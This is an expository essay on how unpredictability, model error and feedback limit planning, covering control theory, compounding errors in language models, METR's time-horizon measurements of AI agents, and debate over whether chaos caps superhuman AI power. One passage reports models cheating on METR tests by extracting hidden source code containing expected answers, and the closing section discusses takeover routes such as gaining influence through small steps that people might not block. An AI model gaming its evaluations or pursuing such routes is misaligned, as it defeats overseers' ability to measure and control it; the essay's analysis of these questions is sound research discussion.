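An agent with a perfect model of its environment can do no better than to plan over the whole period on which it will be judged. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent may do better by planning over a shorter period if its model is inaccurate because it was estimated from data.

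This happens because a longer horizon gives the agent more plans to choose from, and it tends to choose one whose value its model overestimates. Suppose there are two options at each step, and the agent's estimate of each plan's value has an independent error of the same typical size. If it plans one step ahead, it compares two plans, and the more favorable of the two errors averages 0.56 times that size. If it plans ten steps ahead, it compares 1,024 plans, and the most favorable error averages about 3.2 times that size, which can easily make a bad plan look better than a good one.

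Jiang and colleagues' bound on the agent's loss has two parts. The first grows as the horizon gets shorter, because the agent ignores later rewards, and the second grows as the horizon gets longer, because more policies could look best. The second part shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best horizon balances the two parts. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same trade-off and notes that the best horizon lengthens as the model improves.

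A model's accuracy may also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where they build up slowly. The agent learned significantly more efficiently than agents that used a model without this adjustment and agents that used no model.

The best planning horizon can also be shorter than the period over which a model's predictions stay reliable. In *Certified World Models* (2026), one model had a certified prediction horizon of 82 steps, but planning worked best at 41. For another, the figures were 156 and 78. The certificates gave safe upper limits for planning, but they did no better than choosing the horizon by trial and error. Another test, with a learned model of a simulated two-link pendulum, was inconclusive.

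### Staying out of unpredictable regions

Sometimes an agent can avoid the unpredictable part of its environment. Jeffrey Heninger, who calculated that nobody could predict a pinball's path beyond about twelve bounces, also describes how professionals play. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Catching the ball stops it, so earlier uncertainty about its motion no longer matters.

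Suppose a pinball player aims for the ramp and hits it 95% of the time, and a miss sends the ball among the disks, where it is lost half the time. The player then loses the ball on 2.5% of shots and gets 40 shots from each ball on average. A player who always shoots at the disks averages two. The first player needs to know that the ball often gets lost among the disks, but almost nothing about how it bounces there. Pilots likewise fly around thunderstorms without forecasting the air currents inside.

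This strategy works only if a predictable route to the goal exists. If the points were all among the disks, the careful player would keep the ball for a long time and score nothing. An agent may also have to accept a lower reward in exchange for reliability, as when a pilot burns extra fuel to fly around a storm.

### How much an agent must observe

With feedback, an agent can rely on regular observations instead of long forecasts. The *data-rate theorem*, several versions of which control theorists proved around 2000, gives the minimum rate of information the agent needs. In the simplest version, deviations grow by a factor a greater than 1 at each step, and a controller can keep them bounded only if it receives more than log₂ a bits of information per step, or at least log₂ a bits if there are no disturbances.

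The reason is easy to see if we follow the agent's uncertainty. Suppose it knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval of width W. A message of R bits can divide this interval into 2ᴿ equal parts and identify the right one, which leaves a width of W/2ᴿ. The system then stretches this by a factor of a, and a new disturbance adds a further width w:

next width = aW/2ᴿ + w

With a = 2 and one bit per step, the width grows by w at every step without limit. With two bits per step, it settles at 2w. The agent can cancel the part of the deviation it knows about, but not the part that remains uncertain.

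Near 0.75, deviations in the map double at each step, so an agent needs more than one bit of information per step. In Heninger's simplified pinball, uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so steering the ball along a chosen path would take at least 2.3 bits per bounce. The 40-variable weather model has 13 directions in which errors grow, and the fastest-growing errors double in about two days, which suggests that a controller needs at most about six bits a day. The controller normally received 160 noisy measurements a day. These requirements are modest, and real controllers fail more often because their observations arrive late or describe the wrong variables than because the observations carry too few bits.

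Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a more general bound in 2000. They measured an agent's control over a system by how much it reduces the *entropy* of the system's state, which is the uncertainty about the state in bits. They proved that

reduction with observation ≤ largest reduction without observation + information gained

Suppose a coin is hidden in a box, equally likely to show heads or tails, and an agent can either turn it over or leave it. Without looking, the agent cannot make heads more likely. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can always leave the coin showing heads. If its view is blurred and it reads the coin correctly only 90% of the time, it gains about 0.53 bits, and by turning the coin over whenever it reads tails, it leaves heads showing 90% of the time. This reduces the uncertainty about the coin's final state from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the agent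 has used all the information it gained to control the coin.

If a system multiplies deviations by a at each step, it adds log₂ a bits of uncertainty per step, and under the data-rate theorem a controller has to remove them as fast as they appear. Touchette and Lloyd's bound allows for systems in which an agent can reduce uncertainty without observing anything. For example, a rigid pendulum balanced upside down will normally fall, but a motor with no sensor can keep it upright by shaking its pivot up and down fast enough.

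### When the effects of actions are too random

An agent that observes everything perfectly can still fail if it cannot rely on the effects of its own actions. In 1977 Michael Athans, Richard Ku and Stanley Gershwin showed that an agent can tolerate such unreliability only up to a sharp limit. They called this the *uncertainty threshold principle*.

Suppose a deviation x becomes ax + bu + w at the next step, where u is the agent's push and w is a random disturbance with mean 0. The effect b of the push varies independently from step to step, with mean b̄ and variance σ². The agent knows a, b̄ and σ², and sees x exactly, but it has to choose u before it learns b. Apart from the disturbance, the expected squared deviation at the next step is

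(ax + b̄u)² + σ²u²

A stronger push brings the average closer to zero but also adds more randomness. The best compromise is u = −ab̄x/(b̄² + σ²), which leaves an expected squared deviation of

[a²σ²/(b̄² + σ²)] · x²

The disturbance then adds its own variance. If the factor in square brackets is less than 1, the expected squared deviation stays bounded. If it is 1 or more, the expected squared deviation grows without limit. No action at any step can achieve a smaller factor, so a cleverer or more far-sighted policy would not help. For a greater than 1, the condition for success is therefore

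σ² < b̄²/(a² − 1)

With a = 2 and a mean effect of 1, the variance of the effect must stay below 1/3. The table's last column gives the long-run expected squared deviation as a multiple of the disturbance's variance.

| Variance of the effect, σ² | Best factor per step | Long-run squared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 13 |
| 1/3 | 1 | No limit |
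| 0.5 | 1.33 | No limit |

The threshold depends on measuring failure by the expected square, which gives great weight to rare, large deviations. If the effect is equally likely to be 0.29 or 1.71, its variance is 0.5. With the best push, the size of the deviation is then multiplied by 0.28 half the time and by 1.61 the other half. Its square grows by a third per step on average, but over many steps the typical deviation shrinks by about a third per step until the disturbances dominate. An agent may therefore succeed beyond the threshold if it only needs to stay within bounds most of the time, but it will eventually fail if it cannot tolerate a single very large deviation.

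More frequent corrections also help. If the agent can act twice as often, deviations grow by a factor of only √2 between actions, and the variance in the effect of a push can be anything below 1, rather than below 1/3, provided that the effect still varies independently from push to push. If the effect is unknown but always the same, the agent can learn it by pushing and watching, and the limit on variance does not apply.

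### Where feedback does not help

An agent that uses feedback still has to predict as far ahead as the delay between observing something and being able to change it. If that delay is long, the agent needs a long forecast. Suppose the agent holding the map at 0.75 receives each measurement late, and each step still adds a random shift of about 0.0001. With no delay, the typical deviation is 0.0001. With a delay of five steps, the best possible controller leaves a deviation of about 0.004. With a delay of ten steps, the deviation would be about 0.12, so the agent has lost control. A forecast would fail after about the same number of steps.

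This is why a person can balance a broom on one finger but not a pencil. In the fifth of a second a person takes to react, a broom's tilt roughly doubles, while a pencil's grows about sixfold. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method of Ott and colleagues to systems that change as fast as their controller can react, by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. This gives the controller time to act, but any measurement error grows in the meantime.

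To rely on feedback, an agent must also be able to undo its mistakes. If the value in the map strays too far from 0.75, the agent loses only the time the value takes to return. But a surgeon who cuts the wrong nerve may have no way to repair it, however quickly she notices. Traps make learning dangerous for the same reason. Irreversible acts are a problem even for an agent that knows all the rules, because it must foresee the consequences before it acts. It can sometimes divide such an act into smaller steps and check the result of each one.

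An agent with only one attempt can still use feedback if it can observe and adjust along the way. An unguided shell fired 0.1 degrees off line misses a target 20 km away by 35 meters, and the gunner cannot correct it after firing. A guided missile also flies only once, but it can correct the same error until just before it arrives. Bets on a die and votes in an election, like the shell, cannot be adjusted once made. People can learn from repeated bets or elections, but this improves only later attempts.

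An agent cannot correct a deviation it cannot detect. In Lorenz's three-variable model, the two wings are mirror images, and one of the variables, z, behaves identically in both. An agent that measures only z cannot tell which wing the system is in, so it doesn't know when to act. Miyoshi and Sun found that their controller, designed to keep the system in one wing, worked with measurements of any combination of variables except z alone. Nudging only z was still enough to control the system, as long as the controller measured at least one of the other variables.

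## How errors accumulate in today's learned models and long tasks

Feedback works because the agent keeps replacing its predictions with new observations. A learned simulator that runs by itself gets no new observations, so nothing corrects its mistakes. A language model that doesn't check its work during a long task has a similar problem. Errors accumulate in both cases, and some researchers conclude that present AI systems are close to a limit. Whether they are depends on where the errors come from. Better training can remove a model's own mistakes, but no agent can avoid errors caused by randomness or by a starting state that nobody can measure exactly.

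### Why a simulator drifts

Engineers usually train a learned simulator to predict one step. It receives a real state and an action, such as a camera image and a movement of a robot's arm, and predicts the next state. To simulate a longer period, they feed each prediction back in as the next input. A video model that produces 24 frames per second this way makes 1,440 predictions a minute, and only the first starts from a real image.

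Suppose the model adds an error of 0.01 at each step. The total after 100 steps depends on how the environment treats earlier errors:

- If it shrinks them by 10% per step, as a thermostat does, the total settles at 0.1.
- If it leaves them unchanged, the total reaches 1.
- If it enlarges them by 10% per step, the total would be almost 1,400, so the simulation soon has nothing to do with reality.

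In the first two environments, the drift comes entirely from the model. The third also amplifies measurement errors, so even a forecaster who knew its exact rules would fail to predict it.

A second cause of drift is that the model is trained only on real states. After a few steps, its input is its own slightly wrong output, perhaps an image in which the robot's gripper has begun to blur. Its training data included no such images, so it makes a larger error. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 plus 5% of the error already present. Even in the environment that leaves errors unchanged, the total after 100 steps is then about 26, compared with 1 if each step added only 0.01. Small errors grow exponentially, as they do in chaos, but here the growth comes from the training and not from the environment. Engineers can reduce it by also training the model on its own outputs, or by making each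 prediction cover a longer period so that the simulation needs fewer steps.

How long a simulator stays useful also depends on what people use it for. An AI weather model, for example, can keep producing a realistic cycle of seasons long after its forecasts for particular days have become unreliable.

### Keeping a running total

A language model can also act as a simulator if someone describes a situation and an action and asks what happens next. Keeping track of a single number is about the simplest case. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to test whether models can carry out a plan they are given.

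Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model got a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The rules were exact, nothing was random, and the model had all the information it needed, so 100% accuracy was possible and any mistake came from the model.

Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell as the run went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying over old ones.

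To find out why, they replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the model made at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but wrong answers in the record still led to more mistakes.

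Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to produce likely text, or because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

Written reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 2,176, 432 and 120 numbers respectively with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could add no more than about six. An ordinary computer program can add a billion whole numbers without a mistake, so an agent that can write and run one would not have this problem. Sinha and colleagues note that programs can't do every step of a real task, since some steps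 require judgement.

### Success as a power of reliability

A simple argument suggests that learned models will always fail at long tasks, because small error rates compound over many steps. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha and colleagues trace their version of this argument to Yann LeCun, who included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in a 2023 talk.

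| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the formula. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks negligible on a single-step test, but it makes the tasks an agent can complete ten times as long. GPT-5's result of 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy corresponds to about one mistake per 10,000 steps, if the error rate was constant.

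The argument also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose a 100-step task has ten parts of ten steps each, and a test at the end of each part shows whether it worked. An agent with 99% reliability per step completes a part 90% of the time. If it can try each part up to three times, it completes the whole task 99% of the time instead of 37%, with only about 10% more work. This requires a test that detects failure and a way to start the part again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that AI agents can now do longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to their mistakes.

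The highest achievable success rate also depends on what causes the remaining errors. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps and can't retry them, so it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If no agent could have foreseen the causes of those failures, then 37% is the ceiling for every agent. If the failures are arithmetic slips, the ceiling is 100%, because a better agent could avoid them.

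### A half-life for AI agents

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organization, measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. They time skilled people on software tasks, have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, measured in human working time rather than in steps or the time the agent takes.

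Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysts call this a constant *hazard rate*. It gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds at a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent.

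We can compare this prediction with METR's measurements on its original set of tasks. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) gives those for GPT-5 in a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of almost five hours, which METR's David Rein discussed on the AXRP podcast in January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
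| Constant hazard | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord thought the first ratio was close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data are. The last ratio is much harder to reconcile with the prediction, because a constant hazard rate would give Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

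Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting these errors might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. This would change the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.09 to 0.16, which is still half the prediction. But METR considers these corrections very uncertain, and the largest ones it cannot rule out would together raise the ratio to 0.35, above the prediction. One model's ratio therefore can't refute the constant hazard.

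### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. He had seen a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula,

chance of success = exp[−(t/s)^k]

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on very long tasks.

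Ord had already noticed this difference in 2025. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. With a constant hazard, twelve hours would be eight half-lives, and the success rate would be 0.4%. (Ord's own figure of 6.25% is the correct value for six hours.)

The choice of formula matters most for jobs that require high reliability. For an agent with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while k = 0.6 implies 15 seconds. Ord adds that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the flexible formula and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, so the actual 99% horizons are unknown.

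A falling curve of this kind can come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, so it does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within every task, but the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is 0.24, instead of the 0.32 expected if all tasks had the same half-life, because the longest successes come mostly from the easier group. Tasks do differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

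Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish these explanations and suggests using repeated runs instead. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding twice at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a similar task that is twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of the longer task is safer than the first, so succeeding once at the longer task should be more common than succeeding twice at the shorter one, and if the hazard rises, it should be less common.

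Zhao found no model in METR's data whose hazard clearly fell. The comparison suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models on METR's original tasks. On the newer set, it suggested a rising hazard for nine out of ten models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The results also assume that different runs fail independently. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, and although Zhao checked the work, it needs independent confirmation.

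Even if Zhao is right, the hazard may not rise within a task. A task that takes people twice as long may instead be more than twice as hard for an AI agent. To find out, researchers would need to stop the same task at several points and run each version repeatedly.

### What the growth in task length implies

The highest 50% horizon METR had published was about one hour in April 2025, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In Ord's original model, this means the chance of failing in each minute of human work fell to a sixteenth or less in thirteen months, which raised the limit that errors place on task length.

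METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the exact time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is unknown. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Some agents also cheat. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

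The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the rate of growth by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But one tenfold increase in the horizon may not represent as much progress as another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so an increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

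Horizons measured on real work are shorter. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If an agent had the same chance of failing in each hour of work, whatever the task, a 46% success rate would fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long. The observed rate of 35% also suggests that tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

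Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He is probably right about what AI can do now, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks of four to eight hours. But success rates on these messier tasks at least doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

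None of this shows that error rates can keep falling indefinitely. Almost all failures on METR's tasks are probably avoidable, because the instructions are clear and a computer can check the result. Even perfect reliability on such tasks would not help an agent with a task whose outcome depends on a random event.

### When checking is slow or expensive

METR describes a typical task of several hours as repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. The agent can run the program, see what is wrong and try again, so it has feedback throughout. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which an agent learns of a mistake only at the end or cannot undo it.

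*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. In one test, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

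Performance is also much lower in some physical and visual tasks. METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Poor perception is a fault of the agent, since people can see the same screen and coffee machine.

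The position paper *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman agents in games, mathematics and coding because trying an action there takes almost no money or time. In robotics, machine learning engineering and scientific experiments, each action takes money or time, and the paper considers this the true bottleneck.

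Experiments can take far longer in some environments than in others. A thousand copies of an agent can run 100,000 ten-second software tests in 17 minutes, whereas a thousand laboratories need more than eight years to run 100,000 experiments that take a month each. Slow experiments limit how fast the agent learns, but not what it can eventually achieve.

The paper's remedy is to let agents practise in learned world models instead of the real world. As Zhu notes, accurate simulators of real environments may not exist, and a learned one is useful only while it stays accurate. If a simulator is reliable for 80 steps, an agent can practise a 1,000-step task in stretches of 80, but it needs real observations from at least 13 points in the task as starting points. Engineers also have to compare the simulator with real trials to find out how many steps it stays reliable.

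## Whether unpredictability limits superhuman AI

Even an AI system that made no avoidable mistakes would face the ceilings that chaos and randomness impose on every agent. Some writers infer that an AI far more intelligent than any person would not be far more powerful. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Great power over the world depends on plans that run for years.
2. A long plan works only if the planner can predict its results.
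3. In human affairs, prediction soon reaches a ceiling, and skilled people are already close to it.
4. Intelligence beyond the human level therefore brings little extra power.

Richens and colleagues also suggested a limit on strong AI, but theirs comes from rules that an agent cannot learn. The proposed limit from unpredictability would apply even to an agent that knew all the rules. Its proponents defend different steps of the argument and differ in how much they claim.

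### Chaos and the human brain

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider an AI with unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system also applies to weaker ones. They point out that it could fail to outperform people at a task either because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence does it badly. They put predicting a chaotic system in the second group. Because better planning requires better prediction, they conclude that chaotic systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence".

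They accept that long-run averages are often predictable when details are not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But sometimes even the averages can't be predicted, because they may drift unpredictably or the system may settle into one of several kinds of behavior depending on how it starts. Both might happen in an economy, though neither happens in the map 4x(1 − x).

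People may be chaotic too. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances. It is not known whether a whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different behavior, but Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behavior are probably inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term. Heninger and Johnson also say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to exceed human performance, and they do not claim that AI will be weak in general.

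### The engineer and the chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science. In these fields, other people can judge work when it is finished. They expect AI to have much less of an advantage in planning a company's ten-year strategy, because nobody can judge the strategy until the company has carried it out.

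Some argue that unpredictability limits superhuman AI because even the best possible forecast gets worse as the horizon lengthens, until it is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra skill would then help most at middle horizons, where the answer is neither obvious nor unknowable. On this view, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would compete with people who had powerful AI tools. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If extra intelligence does little to improve strategy, the first firm has no decisive advantage. People could also use AI tools to secure their computers against attack.

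They cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This evidence only weakly supports premise 3. Medical schools select directly for academic ability, while boards and voters also look for ambition, experience and connections. The scores also cover only the human range, so they cannot show what an agent far outside it could do.

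Barak and Edelman's argument about training has only partly held up. They noted that trial and error rarely works on a long task whose only reward comes at the end, as with the combination lock, and that reinforcement learning had so far had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Reinforcement learning has since helped to produce systems that can do hours of mathematics or programming. But these tasks have checkable results, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at such tasks. Their doubts were about plans that run for years.

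One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so it could be dangerous even if returns generally diminish. Another pointed out that scientists often pursue programs lasting decades, while many politicians plan only as far as the next election.

### A prediction that can fail

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned premise 3 into testable predictions. They think that in most areas, unlike chess, human performance is already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that comes from randomness in the events themselves. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act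 against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the passage.

### Plans that need no long forecast

Critics of the argument from chaos object that it would also rule out human achievement. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead or one another's thoughts a minute ahead, but they have built cities and gone to the moon. To accept these achievements and still argue that chaos prevents AI from far surpassing people, a proponent has to add that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. This is hard to show, because it would mean that human science and engineering are nearly finished.

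Critics also argue that powerful agents don't need long forecasts. A capable planner can choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, just as a professional pinball player keeps the ball away from the disks that make its path hard to predict. For example, an agent that wants to be rich in ten years could bet everything on the price of oil in 2036, or it could start several small businesses, close the ones that lose money and expand the others. The second plan also takes ten years, but it never requires forecasting more than a few months ahead.

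An agent can also succeed by reacting quickly instead of predicting. Engineers in Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors, although it cannot predict what its opponent will choose. A high-speed camera records the opponent's hand as it takes shape, and the robot forms the winning sign in time.

Defenders of the argument can answer that these methods work best when no other agents oppose them. Small corrections can hold a chaotic system steady only while the controller keeps watching it. Other agents who are also watching can undo each small push with one of their own, which may take much less intelligence than planning the original push. They can also make themselves unpredictable by choosing at random, as in matching pennies. Some decisions, such as starting a war, cannot be undone by later corrections.

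Whether premises 1 and 2 hold therefore depends on which routes to power are available. An agent that can gain influence through many small, reversible steps needs little long-range prediction. If people notice and block those steps, the agent may have to rely entirely on a plan it cannot test.

### Whether a small advantage stays small

An AI that competes with people needs only to predict better than they do. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this point against a related argument, which is based on computational hardness instead of chaos. According to that argument, many important problems become intractable as they grow, so even a far better agent can solve only slightly larger ones. The rewards and long-term consequences would therefore be only slightly greater.

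Branwen questions nearly every step, and two of his replies also apply to unpredictability. The first is that humans and machines face the same limit. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better imperfect rules of thumb. The second is that small advantages add up. In 2016 the best chess program had an expected score of about 94% against the strongest human player at his peak, which would give it about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

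Even a tiny advantage adds up over many contests. An agent that wins 54% of independent contests wins the majority of 101 contests about 79% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 contests more than 99% of the time. But this helps only if the agent can lose some contests and still succeed. If its plan requires winning ten such contests in a row, it succeeds about once in 470 attempts, compared with once in 1,024 for an agent with no advantage. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for an agent that relies on a single elaborate scheme than for one that trades, negotiates or does research thousands of times.

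Branwen also compares humans with cats. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons, and he assumes that each extra neuron added less than the one before, but humans still took over the planet.

However, the outcome of a contest depends on each side's starting resources as well as its intelligence. Today's chess programs can give a top human player an advantage worth about 2.4 pawns and still play about evenly, but even a perfect program would lose if it gave up enough pieces. People start with a very large advantage over AI systems because they hold almost all the world's money, land and weapons. It is uncertain how long this advantage would last, since companies are deliberately giving AI systems money to spend and computers to run.

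The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that the resulting models will make current claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a limit from the weaknesses of current systems. It does not answer the argument from chaos, because self-improvement makes an agent more skilled without raising the limit on how well chaotic systems can be predicted.

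### How far ahead people can predict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock supplied much of the evidence for premise 3. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. Simple statistical rules did better than the average expert. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts reached about five years ahead.

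Some topics can be predicted further ahead than others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Both kinds of event are rare and develop slowly, so these questions were easier to forecast than most.

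The best forecasters can also predict events further ahead than others. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on *superforecasters*, the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

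If errors in human affairs grew as they do in the map 4x(1 − x), a forecaster whose starting error was a tenth of what she could tolerate would have to reduce it by a factor of 10,000 to predict five times as far ahead. Superforecasters had no information that precise. Much of ordinary forecasters' failure at that range therefore probably came from avoidable mistakes rather than a limit on predictability. The result does not show how much the superforecasters could still have improved.

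Individual lives look harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables recorded between a child's birth and age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers held back some of the outcomes to score the predictions.

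The best entries from the 160 teams with valid submissions explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the complex methods, as premise 3 would suggest.

But the teams had only about 2,000 complete examples to learn from, and the survey missed much of what happened to the families. Lundberg and others later interviewed 40 of the families and traced the errors to things the survey had not measured and to the difficulty of learning from so few cases. As Yan and Rahal argued, some errors that seem unavoidable may be avoidable with richer records. An agent dealing with a family in person would also learn about a job loss when it happened, so it would not need to predict it six years in advance.

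### AI forecasters against people

In 2025 the newsletter Telling the Future said that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Its 2026 article *Tetlock Among the Machines* says the models have come close. The same person wrote both pieces and now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

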